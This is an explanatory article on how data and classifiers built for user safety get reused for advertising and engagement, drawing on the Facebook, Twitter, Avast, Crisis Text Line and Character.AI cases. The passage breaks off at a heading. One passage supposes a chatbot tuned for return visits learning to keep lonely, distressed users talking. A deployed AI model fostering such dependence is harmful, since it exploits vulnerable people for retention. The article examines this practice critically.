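# When safety oversight data and classifiers are reused for engagement and advertising

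## What oversight data is and how it comes to be reused

From 2014 to 2019, more than 140 million people gave Twitter a phone number or email address after the company told them this would help secure their accounts. Twitter also let advertisers use those details to target ads at specific people, according to the complaint behind its $150 million settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

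Those phone numbers are an example of oversight data, meaning the logs, identifiers, reports and classifier outputs that companies collect to protect users or to monitor an AI system. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, usually with a confidence score. Repurposing means using such data, or the classifier itself, for an aim other than the one that justified collecting or building it. These aims are mostly commercial: advertising, pricing, the sale of analytics, and engagement optimization, which means changing a product, ranking or model so that people use it more or return more often. Companies often measure the success of engagement optimization by retention, the share of users who return.

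### What the material reveals

Most oversight data consists of raw logs. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), which covers the chatbot ChatGPT, lists IP addresses, device details, times of access, the features a person uses and the feedback they submit on answers. An analyst can use a few weeks of these records to work out roughly when someone sleeps, where they live and what they come back for. A security team needs this information to spot a stolen account. A growth team, whose job is to raise user numbers and retention, can compute retention from the same records. The purposes are often mixed from the start. For example, OpenAI estimates a user's general location from the IP address "for security reasons and to make your product experience better". When a log serves both purposes from the start, it is hard to say which use came second, and so whether anyone has repurposed the data.

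Identifiers collected for protection are a simpler case. A phone number reveals little on its own, but it is useful to marketers because it stays the same for years and other companies, such as shops, airlines and data brokers, may also have it on file. A number given for login codes is also unusually reliable, because the user has to enter a texted code, which proves that the number works and that the user has the phone at hand.

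A safety label is a score or flag that a classifier attaches to a user, message or advertiser, such as "possible self-harm" or "likely fraud". Outsiders rarely see real labels, but some figures came out in the lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old ChatGPT user in California. According to the complaint, as described in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Tech Policy Press), OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death and told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (Bloomberg Government, 2025). Labels like these turn a judgement about someone's state of mind, which the person may never have stated outright, into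 a number that software can sort, average and filter without anyone reading a chat.

A company can also reuse a classifier without reusing the oversight data. It can run one built to find distress on next year's messages, or on another product for another team. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long survey of large general-purpose models, treats this as a risk of the technology itself, because such models learn general features that make them easy to adapt to tasks nobody foresaw. One of its examples is "overlearning", where a model trained for one task also learns features that reveal other things.

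Labels and classifiers are derived data, meaning anything computed from the original records, including scores, summaries and trained models. Deleting a chat does not by itself delete the score computed from it and does not undo any training.

### Four routes to a second use

Oversight data reaches a commercial use by matching, transfer, scoring or tuning.

An advertiser uploads a list of contact details, known as a custom audience, and the platform uses these identifiers to match the list to its own users. ChatGPT now has such a tool. According to OpenAI's help page for advertisers, *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign*, the list can hold email addresses or phone numbers, raw or hashed. The advertiser can then include the matched people in a campaign, exclude them, or raise its maximum bid for them by up to ten times. Including people or adjusting bids requires at least 25,000 matched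 users. A hash is a fixed-length string computed from the address or number. The same input always gives the same string, so two companies can find the people they have in common by comparing strings. Hashing therefore keeps the raw address or number out of the file but doesn't prevent the match. OpenAI also tells users on another help page that it shares hashed emails or phone numbers with social networks and ad platforms to market its own products to them.

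Transfer means that someone else obtains the records, either on their own or along with the company that collected them. A tool that monitors browsing to block malicious sites accumulates a browsing history, and market researchers pay for such histories. Data can also be transferred without anyone setting out to sell it. For example, OpenAI's privacy policy allows personal data to pass to a successor "along with other assets" in a merger or bankruptcy.

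Safety labels come to be reused through scores. A fraud score built to remove bad advertisers can also be used in the auction that sets their prices, or in the ranking that decides who sees their ads. Where a company sets its threshold, the score above which it acts, can matter just as much. In the figures given in the Raine complaint, a threshold of 50% catches 181 messages and one of 90% catches 23, so raising it drops 87% of the cases with no change to the classifier. A company can have legitimate reasons to set a high threshold, above all to avoid false alarms. But if each intervention reduces revenue or use, it also has a commercial reason, and outsiders can't tell which one explains the choice.

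Developers tune a chatbot toward answers that do well on some measure, which could be based on user ratings, reports or wellbeing scores. Suppose a provider finds that lonely users return more often. It can use its loneliness measure to help those users by training the chatbot against signs of unhealthy dependence. But if it trains for return visits instead, the chatbot may learn to do whatever keeps lonely people talking, even if nobody at the company wanted that.

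### One row of a log

A hypothetical chatbot provider makes the routes easier to follow. It sells subscriptions, shows ads to free users, and runs a classifier that scores every message for possible distress. When the score passes 0.80, the product shows a card with helpline numbers. Each scored message adds a row like this one to a log:

| Field | Value | Protective reason to keep it |
| --- | --- | --- |
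| time | 14 November, 02:13 | Reconstruct a crisis in order |
| account_id | u_58213 | Find earlier warnings for the same person |
| phone_hash | 7c40… | Send login codes only to a verified number |
| device_id | a91f… | Detect a stolen account |
| plan | free | Check that free users get the same protection |
| conversation_id | c_90417 | Let a reviewer open the chat |
| classifier | distress_v4 | Trace errors to a version |
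| distress_score | 0.87 | Decide whether to step in |
| action | helpline card shown | Audit the response |
| user_feedback | thumbs down | Find answers that went badly |
| returned_24h | yes | See whether the person came back |

Every field has a defensible safety purpose, and nearly every one has a commercial use as well.

Safety reviewers might ask for all rows above 0.80 where no card appeared. Real providers have people in this role. OpenAI's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* describes automated monitoring for serious misuse, with possible human review of the most critical risks, such as threats to someone's life. Model trainers would want the rows with both a high score and a thumbs down, since these suggest that the model handled the conversation badly.

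The growth team might run an A/B test, which gives two groups of users different versions and compares the results, and look at return rates for users who score above and below 0.80. The team could use this comparison to check that a new version does not keep people in distress coming back, but the same query would also show which version retains them longest.

According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the company's ad system chooses ads using the context and intent of the current conversation and, if the user has ad personalization on, selected signals from their wider use of ChatGPT. The hypothetical provider's ad software could use distress_score either to withhold ads or to choose them.

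The row has no field for permitted uses. This is normal because, as Shastri, Wasserman and Chidambaram (2019) explain in *The Seven Sins of Personal-Data Processing Systems Under GDPR*, software designers attach a purpose to programs and models, and treat data as a helper resource that any program may use. They argue that under European privacy law, each item of personal data would need its own list of allowed and forbidden purposes, which could change over time. Without such a list, an engineer with access to the table has no technical signal that a query is not permitted.

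### Why the second use is tempting

The company has already paid to collect the data, so another query costs almost nothing. The data is also good, because users have confirmed their phone numbers, reviewers have corrected the classifier's mistakes, and people tend to be truthful with a system that they think is protecting them. The account ID links it to the company's other data about the user, and large firms have a lot of that. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) describes a Stanford study that compared the privacy documents of six US chatbot developers and found that companies with many products, such as Google and Meta, routinely merge chat interactions with searches, purchases and social media activity.

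Methods can be reused as well as data. In a passage from *Infoglut* that Carrigan (2015) reproduced in *the irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep*, the media scholar Mark Andrejevic quotes an analyst on how the techniques that detect fraud also identify customers who are likely to switch phone companies. The same techniques therefore serve both safety and customer retention. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) observes that much of the data companies now mine was first collected for a different purpose. This practice is in tension with purpose limitation, the legal principle that personal data collected for one stated purpose may not be used for an incompatible one.

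Providers have reasons not to reuse safety data, including Twitter's penalty. A commercial team may also not need the safety label. Ordinary usage logs can show that someone chats at 2 a.m. every night, and an ad system that reads the current conversation can detect sadness without using a distress score. So a provider could keep its safety labels strictly separate and still have ads or features that respond to distress.

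### Function creep

Scholars call the general pattern function creep. Hundreds of publications a year use the term, but in *The concept of function creep* (2021), the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops reports that nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. He asks why people say "function creep" instead of "innovation" when both describe a system acquiring new uses. He defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable" change in what a data-processing system is properly there to do.

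The hypothetical provider fits this definition. Suppose the distress score begins as a trigger for the helpline card. An engineer adds it to a dashboard so that managers can see how often the card appears. The dashboard feeds the weekly report on product experiments, and a few months later a growth analyst who already reads the report starts to group users by score. The change is imperceptible because each step seems to differ little from the one before. Together the steps are transformative, because a tool for helping people in distress has become a tool for studying what they are worth to the provider. The result is contestable because the provider never debated the final use, as it would have had to if someone had proposed it at the start. On Koops's account, calling a change function creep is a way to demand that debate after the fact.

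In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Kornweitz objects that Koops's account treats function creep as an exception. He writes that algorithmic systems "are built to be repurposed", and that it is a mistake to imagine they begin with a clearly bounded function and later stray from it. Koops would have organizations regularly assess what a system is doing and, if it has changed, either justify the change or make it more acceptable. If Kornweitz is right, such reviews start from a purpose that somebody powerful got to define, and it would be more useful to ask who that was.

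Oversight data gives each of them some support. Twitter told users what the phone numbers were for, so using them for something else departed from a stated purpose, and the FTC could hold the company to that purpose. Kornweitz's description much better fits a general-purpose classifier, or a log that serves "security and product experience" from the start.

### How strong the evidence is

Some claims about repurposing have much stronger evidence than others, so it helps to sort them into three grades: documented, permitted by the provider's terms, and feared.

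Reuse is documented when a regulator's case, a court record, a company's own statements or a repeatable test shows that it happened. Twitter's reuse meets this standard, although the case was settled rather than tried. Ad targeting by contact list in ChatGPT also meets it. The reporter Joseph Cox bought two ads there, and his article *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (Cox, 2026) describes how advertisers can target people by the topic of their prompts, or by an email address, phone number or Android advertising ID.

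Reuse counts as permitted when the provider's terms leave room for it but nobody has shown that it occurs. OpenAI's help page on custom audiences does not specify whether a phone number given only for security can produce a match. Its privacy policy counts contact information as personal data and lists ad personalization for Free and Go users among the purposes for which personal data is used. The terms therefore leave room for such a match, but they do not show that it takes place.

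Fears about reuse are based on argument. In a letter to OpenAI, Markey (2026), a US senator, asked whether people who discuss a crisis with ChatGPT would later see ads informed by that conversation, and called such spillover "not only possible but predictable". Jennifer King, who led the Stanford study, imagines that a user asks for low-sugar recipes, the system classifies them as vulnerable in health, and they start to see ads for medication. Both are plausible accounts of how ad targeting could work, but neither includes an actual case.

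The grades rank only the strength of the evidence for each use, so a feared use may be far more harmful than a documented one. A lack of documentation is also not very reassuring when only the company can see its logs.

Some repurposing is also plainly good. If the hypothetical provider finds that its model gave dangerous answers to people in distress, the flagged conversations are the best material for fixing the model, even though the company collected them for monitoring, not training. Kornweitz gives a medical example. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues took an algorithm designed to score patients' health risks and used it instead to show that it rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients, because it measured need by past spending.

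Companies can also reuse safety data in advertising to protect users. When OpenAI began testing ads, it said it would not show them in accounts it predicts belong to minors, which means the ad system uses an age estimate. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) also bars ads from conversations that show emotional dependence on ChatGPT, significant mental health distress, or vulnerability such as grief and loneliness. Enforcing that rule requires some part of the ad system to judge whether a user is in distress. The document does not state whether this judgement comes from the safety team's classifier or a separate one. Either way, the company could change its rules and use the same signal to target ads instead of withholding them.

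## How security phone numbers became advertising keys

Matching has the strongest evidence of the four routes. Facebook and Twitter both let advertisers reach people through phone numbers those people had given to protect their accounts. Outside researchers showed this for Facebook with experiments they ran more than a year before the FTC's complaint.

### From a customer list to an audience

A shoe shop that wants to show an ad to its past customers on Facebook starts with a file of their contact details. Facebook accepts up to 15 kinds of information, including names, email addresses, phone numbers and dates of birth, according to *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2019), a study of political advertising on the platform.

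Software first puts the details into a standard format, because one stray space would change the hash. It then runs each detail through SHA-256, a public hashing function. One customer's phone number might become a string that starts with 7c40. Facebook runs the same function on the phone numbers attached to its users' accounts, so it can find the account with the matching string and add it to the shop's audience. The shop sees roughly how many people matched, but not who they are, and can then bid to show them its ad.

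The hashing does little to hide the list from Facebook. Many systems add a salt, a random string mixed in before hashing, so that the same input gives different results in different places. Facebook's matching uses none. A US phone number has ten digits, so there are at most ten billion of them, and a computer can hash them all in advance and look up any string that arrives. Facebook could recover uploaded details in this way, as Venkatadri, Lucherini and colleagues point out in *Investigating sources of PII used in Facebook's targeted advertising* (2019). (PII stands for personally identifying information.)

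A match works only if the shop and the platform hold the same detail for the same person. Email addresses often don't match, since many people keep a spare one for shops and discount codes. Security numbers are more dependable because users confirm them, and Facebook's system seems to have favored confirmed details. When the researchers added a phone number and an email address to a profile without confirming them, neither could be used to target ads even a month later, while confirmed ones could be used within six days. Security numbers can also let advertisers target people they could not otherwise match by phone number, such as those who deliberately left their number off their profile.

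### Testing Facebook from the outside

The researchers, from Northeastern and Princeton universities, wanted to know which of the phone numbers it collects Facebook uses to match ads to people. They relied on "potential reach", Facebook's estimate of how many people in an uploaded list were active each day. If adding one number to a list raised the true count, that number belonged to someone advertisers could target. They didn't simply give Facebook a new number, buy an ad aimed at it and see whether the ad appeared, because ads compete in auctions and a missing ad may only mean that another advertiser bid more.

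Facebook had made the estimate less precise to prevent this kind of inference. It reported only multiples of ten, never below 20, and added noise. One list of 77 phone numbers had a potential reach of 70, and adding three more numbers lowered the estimate to 50. Uploading the same list again nearly always gave the same estimate, so the researchers could not average the noise away.

They got around this because the noise depended on the exact contents of the list, including numbers that belonged to nobody. They made fake phone numbers from the Italian country code and 20 random digits, too long to be real. Adding a fake number to a list changed the noise but not the true count. By adding a different pair from a set of 50 fake numbers each time, they could make 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 versions of any list, and so get 1,225 noisy readings of the same audience. Collecting them took up to 20 minutes.

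The researchers used these readings to work out Facebook's calculation. Facebook rounded the true count in steps of two, added a random amount drawn evenly from 20 consecutive values, and rounded the result to a multiple of ten. Because of the first rounding, adding one person often made no difference, so the researchers built a "threshold audience", a list where one more active user would raise the rounded count by two. Two of the 20 possible noise values would then no longer produce the lowest reading, so about a tenth of the 1,225 readings, or 123, should move out of the lowest group. In trials on lists of known numbers, the count of lowest readings either shifted by no more than 60 or dropped by at least 90, so they took a drop of more than 90 as a match. For example, a number was targetable if the lowest reading came up 400 times before they added it and 280 times after. They tested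 the method on fake details and on five real ones of their own, and it gave the right answer each time.

For the main experiment they bought SIM cards and threw out any number that already matched someone. They wiped the test phone before inserting each new card, gave each number to Facebook through one channel only, and then checked it daily for about a month. In every test except the profile one, they set the account's privacy controls to the strictest options. Venkatadri and colleagues got these results:

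| How Facebook received the detail | Targetable by advertisers? | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmed phone number and email on a profile | Yes | Within 6 days |
| Phone number given to the Messenger app | Yes | 9 days |
| Phone number and email for alerts about unfamiliar logins | Yes | 17 days |
| Phone number for two-factor authentication | Yes | 22 days |
| Phone number in a friend's synced contacts | Yes | At most 36 days |
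| Phone number used to join WhatsApp | No | Still no after a month |
| Email in a list uploaded by an advertiser | No | Still no after a month |

Two-factor authentication (2FA) requires a second proof besides the password, here a texted code. Both security channels fed the ad system even though the account's owner had chosen maximum privacy. In the contacts test, the owner had never given Facebook the number, and it did not appear in the data Facebook let them download. *Facebook Is Using Your Two-Factor Authentication Phone Number to Target Advertising* (Schneier, 2018) quotes the journalist Kashmir Hill, who used hidden contact information of this kind to show an ad to Alan Mislove, one of the researchers.

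The team then bought real ads, bidding four times Facebook's default. Ads aimed at the 2FA number, the login-alert number and the number from a friend's contacts reached the right accounts. Ads aimed at the profile and Messenger numbers never appeared, so a test based on ads alone could easily have missed a real route.

The experiment used only three authors' accounts and very few numbers for each channel, so the gap between 17 and 22 days probably means nothing. The positive results are solid, because a number that matched nobody before the test became usable afterwards and, in the security tests, an ad targeted with it reached the right person. The negative results are weaker. Facebook might, for example, have required a detail to appear in several advertisers' lists before linking it to an account, and a single upload would not have revealed that.

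The researchers reported their method to Facebook's security team, which closed the report. Facebook replied that this was not a security vulnerability and that the behavior was "extremely low risk", since the test did not reveal whose account a number belonged to. The reply addressed the leak in the advertising tool but not the use of security numbers for ads. Facebook later stopped showing potential reach for custom audiences, after the researchers found that the estimates could expose users' attributes. This fixed the privacy problem but also removed the figure the audit had relied on.

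### What the FTC's order covered

Facebook introduced two-factor authentication (2FA) in May 2011 and required a phone number to use it until May 2018. For more than two years, the mobile app's 2FA sign-up screen said that to receive codes, "you need to add your mobile phone to your Timeline". Another page listed Facebook's reasons for wanting the number as account security, finding friends and regaining access to an account, but neither page mentioned advertising. In July 2019, the FTC took Facebook to court for deception, arguing that people would have wanted to know their numbers would be used for ads before deciding whether to use 2FA (FTC, 2019).

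Facebook settled for $5 billion, but that figure is a poor measure of what misusing phone numbers cost the company. The government sought civil penalties for violations of a 2012 privacy order, and those counts involved matters such as facial recognition and outside developers' access to data. The misuse of phone numbers was a separate count under the general law against deceptive practices. Facebook neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019).

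The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) bars Facebook from using a phone number for ads, or sharing it for that purpose, if the company has "identified through its source tagging system" that the user gave it for 2FA, password recovery or login alerts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, counted this among the few concrete wins in a settlement it otherwise found disappointing. The group wrote in its summary that Facebook had agreed not to use numbers given for any security feature.

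The order's ban on using security numbers for ads covers only numbers that Facebook obtained before the order took effect. Later numbers fall under a general ban on misrepresenting how Facebook uses data, which allows ad use that the company openly discloses. Facebook may also keep using an old security number for ads if it obtained the same number separately. Someone who gave a number for login codes in 2016 and also put it on their profile could therefore still be targeted through it.

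### Twitter's six years

Twitter collected contact details through three kinds of security prompt. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Other Equitable Relief* (2022), filed on the FTC's behalf, gives a figure for each. About 2 million people gave a phone number for two-factor authentication, which Twitter introduced in May 2013. From June 2015, about 37 million gave a phone number or email address for recovering a lost account. From September 2014, another 104 million gave one or the other after Twitter asked them to re-authenticate because it had detected suspicious activity or suspected that a banned user had returned.

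Nearly three quarters of the total therefore came from people who had to give a phone number or email address to regain full use of their accounts. They had much less choice than someone who turns on 2FA as a precaution, and no screen in the process mentioned ads.

Twitter used these email addresses and phone numbers in two advertising products. Tailored Audiences matched Twitter's users to an advertiser's own list. Partner Audiences matched them to lists from data brokers such as Acxiom and Datalogix, so a company could reach people who had never been its customers. Twitter began matching email addresses in January 2014 and phone numbers that September, and it continued until September 2019. The law firm Alston & Bird described this as selling the information to advertisers, but according to the government, the advertisers brought their own lists and Twitter did the matching.

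Twitter was already under a 2011 FTC order that prohibited it from misrepresenting how it protected users' private information, specifically including email addresses and mobile numbers. Unlike in Facebook's case, the government charged the misuse of security details as a breach of the earlier order, so the $150 million penalty relates to that misuse. The penalty comes to about a dollar for each person affected. In a 2020 filing, Twitter had told investors to expect a fine of $150 million to $250 million, according to Axios' *Twitter to pay $150M for violating FTC privacy order*.

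The settlement also banned Twitter from profiting from the data it had collected deceptively. The FTC announced that Twitter had to offer login protection that needs no phone number, limit employees' access to personal data, run a privacy and security program that examines new products for risks, and report data breaches to the agency. Twitter also had to tell users what it had done, and Digital Trends reported that an alert appeared at the top of their timelines.

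### Could it have been an accident?

Twitter itself disclosed the practice in October 2019 and called it unintentional, MacRumors reported in *Twitter 'Unintentionally' Used Some Customer Data Provided for Account Security for Advertising* (2019). "This was an error and we apologize," the company wrote.

An ordinary database design could produce such an error without anyone deciding to use security data for ads. In this hypothetical example, which uses Twitter's dates, an accounts table has one column for a phone number and another that records whether the user has confirmed it. In May 2013 the security team starts saving 2FA numbers there. In September 2014 the ads team builds phone matching, using a program that reads every confirmed number in the column. The ads engineers cannot tell which screen each number came from. In June 2015 the security team adds the recovery prompt, and the program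 starts using those numbers for ad matching too, with no change to the advertising code.

The mistake would also be hard to notice because it made advertisers' audiences larger, at a company that earned $2.99 billion of its $3.4 billion in 2019 revenue from advertising. A bug that shrank those audiences would bring complaints from advertisers within days.

A third column that recorded the source of each number would have let the matching program skip the security ones. Such a column is a simple purpose tag, a machine-readable label listing the allowed uses of the data. The design gets harder when someone gives the same number twice, once at registration and once for login codes, because the company must then decide which source determines how the number may be used.

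Several facts suggest that the innocent explanation is at least incomplete. Twitter disclosed the ad use in its privacy policy, and an archived version from 2018 lists account security and more relevant ads in the same sentence, as uses of information such as email addresses and phone numbers. Alston & Bird's analysis, *Hefty FTC Penalty Against Twitter Reveals Privacy Policy Disclaimers Not Sufficient* (2022), stresses that this disclosure did not protect the company, because in the FTC's view a general statement in a long document cannot override a specific promise made when someone provides a number. The policy shows that Twitter knowingly used phone numbers for ads, but not that anyone there had noticed that these included security numbers. A lawyer who knew only of a single "phone number" field might have written the same disclosure.

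The 2011 order required Twitter to identify reasonably foreseeable risks of misuse of users' private information and to test its safeguards regularly. A review that traced where phone numbers entered the company and which programs read them should have found the overlap. In the complaint, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that Twitter "knew or should have known" that it was violating the order. The government did not have to establish which was true, because it charged Twitter with misleading users, regardless of anyone's intent.

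Twitter also had a public warning. Venkatadri and colleagues' paper on Facebook named Twitter's Tailored Audiences as a similar product and said it might have similar issues. Schneier, a security expert, posted about the research on October 2, 2018, and a reader asked in the comments what Twitter did with the phone numbers it demanded. Twitter started to fix the problem on September 17, 2019, according to Tom's Hardware's *Twitter Used Contact Info Provided for Two-Factor Authentication for Targeted Ads*. That was almost a year after Schneier's post and about two months after the FTC's complaint against Facebook.

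An accident is therefore quite a believable explanation for 2014, but much less so for 2019. By then, failing to check was a kind of choice, even if no manager ever approved the practice. EFF thought users would lose trust in a basic security measure "whether this was avarice or incompetence".

A missing record of origin is an even weaker excuse for Facebook, because it could have kept security numbers separate from other phone numbers. The 2020 order relies on a source tagging system that could identify security numbers, although the words "add your mobile phone to your Timeline" do suggest that they went into the ordinary profile. If that system existed while Facebook was using the numbers for ads, the ad software did not use the tags. If Facebook built it later, the company could still trace the numbers' origins after the fact.

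### What the platforms do now

X, formerly Twitter, has a notice about the episode in its help pages. The company said in 2019 that it had stopped using security details for advertising. According to the notice, X may still use phone numbers and email addresses collected for other purposes, such as registration, to personalize ads, subject to the user's settings. To follow this policy, X needs some record of where users entered each number. The shared-column explanation assumes Twitter lacked such a record.

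The FTC (2019) announced that its order against Facebook would run for 20 years. Security Magazine reported that the agency has since accused Meta, Facebook's parent company, of violating the order. The order covers more than phone numbers, so the alleged violation may not involve them.

Company statements and legal duties are weaker evidence than a test like the 2018 one. Venkatadri and colleagues thought a new audit of Facebook could use the estimated total number of matched users instead of potential reach. ChatGPT's custom audiences would be harder to check because, under OpenAI's 25,000-user minimum, researchers couldn't confirm a result by aiming an ad at a single phone number.

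## How protective monitoring records were sold or transferred

Facebook and Twitter could let advertisers use a security phone number without giving them the number. But when a company transfers users' records, it loses control of what happens to them, despite the promises it made to those users. An antivirus maker sold its users' browsing records, a crisis helpline shared its conversations with a software company, and a bankrupt chatbot company is now trying to sell its users' chats along with its app.

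### What Avast collected and sold

Avast makes antivirus software and browser extensions. Such software has to check which pages someone opens in order to block malicious sites, but there is much less reason to keep the list. According to the FTC, Avast had collected browsing records since at least 2014 and stored them indefinitely. The records included searches and page visits that could reveal someone's religion, health worries, political leanings or financial situation.

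Avast told people who looked up its extensions that it would "block annoying tracking cookies that collect data on your browsing activities", but it was collecting much the same data itself.

Avast sold browsing data through Jumpshot, a rival antivirus firm it had bought and rebranded as an analytics company. From 2014 to 2020, Jumpshot sold the data to more than 100 other companies, including advertising and marketing firms and data brokers. When Avast mentioned sharing data at all, it said the data would be aggregate and anonymous. An aggregate record might show that 4,000 people visited a shoe shop after using a search engine. But some of Jumpshot's feeds contained records of individual browsers, which could include every website visited, the exact time, the type of device, the city, and an identifier unique to that browser.

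Avast said it used a special algorithm to remove identifying details before the data left. The FTC argued that this was not enough.

### Why the records were not anonymous

An invented feed shows the problem. It contains no names, email addresses or IP addresses:

| browser_id | time | city | page |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| b_4471 | 3 March, 07:58:20 | Leeds | Debt charity, advice on missed loan payments |
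| b_4471 | 3 March, 19:42:07 | Leeds | Shoe shop, order confirmed |
| b_9026 | 3 March, 19:42:31 | Leeds | Shoe shop, order confirmed |
| b_4471 | 9 March, 23:15:48 | Leeds | Clinic, HIV test booking |
| b_4471 | 20 April, 12:06:55 | Leeds | Shoe shop, order confirmed |

Suppose the shoe shop buys this feed. Its own records show that a customer called Anna placed an order at 19:42:07 on 3 March and that nobody else ordered in that second, so browser b_4471 is almost certainly hers. The shop can now read every other row with that identifier and learn about her debts and her HIV test. Removing names from the feed did not protect Anna, because the shop already had her name.

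The exact time makes the first match easy. If the shop takes 8,640 orders a day, or one every ten seconds on average, and orders arrive at random, the chance that no other customer orders in the same second as Anna is e^(−0.1), or about 90%. If Jumpshot had rounded times to the hour, about 360 orders would have fallen in the same hour as hers, so a single purchase would not have been enough to identify her.

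Rounding times to the hour does not help much if the identifier stays the same. The shop can look for customers who ordered in the right hour on both 3 March and 20 April. If it has a million customers who are all equally likely to order, the expected number of other people who fit both by chance is 1,000,000 × (360 / 1,000,000)², or about 0.13, so two purchases are usually enough to identify someone. A new identifier every day would have prevented the shop from matching purchases across days, and an exact match on time would then have exposed only one day of browsing.

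Jumpshot did not always prohibit buyers from identifying the people in its data. The FTC described a contract that gave the advertising group Omnicom an "All Clicks Feed" covering half of Jumpshot's customers in six countries and allowed it to combine the feed with data brokers' records, person by person. Some other buyers' contracts did not ban re-identifying people. The FTC did not report how many people buyers identified, so the evidence is much stronger for the sales and the permission to link records than for what buyers did afterwards.

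Avast settled with the FTC in 2024 for $16.5 million. The final order bans the company from selling, disclosing or licensing browsing data for advertising. Avast must also delete the data it transferred to Jumpshot and any products or algorithms derived from it, which is a form of model deletion. The order came about four years after the sales ended, and the FTC announced no requirement that buyers delete their copies.

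### Crisis conversations and customer service

Crisis Text Line is a US nonprofit whose volunteers counsel people by text message. Its software scans incoming messages for keywords so that the most urgent cases come first. In 2016 its website promised that it "will NEVER share data", but the organization removed that wording in 2017, according to Vice's *Crisis Text Line and the Silicon Valleyfication of Everything*.

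The mental health helpline Crisis Text Line shared anonymized conversations with Loris.ai, a for-profit company started by the helpline's founder, Nancy Lublin. Loris used them to develop software that helps customer service agents judge a customer's mood and choose a reply. The BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship* reported that the company advertised intelligence "drawn from analysing nearly 200 million messages" as the core of its AI. Lublin described one product as a "Grammarly for emotion", after the writing assistant.

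The charity also owned part of Loris, according to Popular Science's *One of the biggest suicide prevention hotlines amends its data-sharing practices*, so it stood to benefit if the software sold well. The best argument for the arrangement is that a free helpline needs money and the charity already held valuable records. In its public defence, the charity said that it sent its terms and privacy policy in an automatic reply to everyone's first message, that all texters agreed to them, and that it had removed all personally identifiable information. It also pointed out that it had never hidden its relationship with Loris.

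After Politico investigated the arrangement in January 2022, critics first challenged the validity of users' consent. Jennifer King, who later led the Stanford study of chatbot privacy policies, asked whether the charity had "actual meaningful, emotional, fully understood consent". Someone who is thinking about suicide is unlikely to study a privacy policy before replying. Popular Science reported that people had to agree to the sharing before they could talk to a counselor, so reading the policy might not have helped much either.

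Privacy experts also doubted that the charity could make the conversations truly anonymous. Free text is harder to anonymize than a table, since a message about a fire at a small school may identify the writer even if it contains no name. However, none of the reports shows that anyone identified a texter or that Loris's customers could read the original messages.

King's other objection would stand even if the anonymization had been perfect. She thought a nonprofit commercializing people's worst moments was different from using them to help others. On this view, the charity wronged people by what it did with their trust. The charity's defence was almost entirely about privacy, and I find no good answer to this objection in it.

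The technology researcher danah boyd, who had been on Crisis Text Line's board since 2012, urged the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in February 2020 to use the charity's service instead of launching a government text line. She argued, among other things, that two services would fragment the data and weaken what analysts could learn from it. After the Politico report, she wrote, "I was wrong when I agreed to this relationship." On January 31, FCC commissioner Brendan Carr asked the charity to end the arrangement, and it did so that evening.

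A vice-president of the charity told the BBC that Loris had not accessed any data since the beginning of 2020, so by then there was little sharing left to stop. The software Loris had already built mattered more. The charity asked Loris to delete the data, but that did not settle what would happen to the software. Loris told Politico that its AI had since "evolved" to include e-commerce and other business data, which describes only what the company added. Vice found no comment on whether Loris would keep selling products made with texters' data. No regulator ordered Loris to destroy those products, and what happened to them is unknown.

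The charity had a stricter agreement with Shout, a British helpline that uses its technology. That agreement allowed the charity to use Shout's anonymized data only to provide and improve the platform for Shout, and both organizations said none of this data went to Loris.

### Character.AI's chats in bankruptcy

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, including some that pose as therapists and doctors. When it filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, it had about 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on the platform. It had faced lawsuits from families who blamed its chatbots for suicides and other harm.

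Users had received conflicting information about their privacy. Character.AI stated in its policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", but the policy also allowed it to transfer personal data if someone bought the business, much as OpenAI's policy does. When users asked the chatbot whether it would share their conversations, it answered "Not without your explicit permission". These details come from court filings by state attorneys general and the US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the US Trustee called the policy "ambiguous" and noted that Character.AI had updated it on July 1, when it was already looking for a buyer.

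In November the company chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been set up the day before. The bidder offered $10 million in cash for the app and its data. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the agreement neither required the buyer to keep existing privacy protections nor limited how it could use or pass on the data. The agreement depended on a court order that would let the chats be transferred without further consent from users, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*.

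Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. The data covered more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors. Under the proposed terms, the buyer could ignore deletion requests and resell the data, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). The coalition argued that bankruptcy does not exempt a company from privacy law, and that any sale must exclude children's chats and other sensitive data.

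Lawyers and policy experts do not all agree on what a buyer could do with the data. Before the agreement with Smirks and Pangs became public, Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Smalley that a new owner would be bound by the old privacy policy but could change its practices if users agreed. She also thought users should have to opt in before their data went to a buyer, a step the November deal was designed to avoid.

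### The auction and the promise about minors

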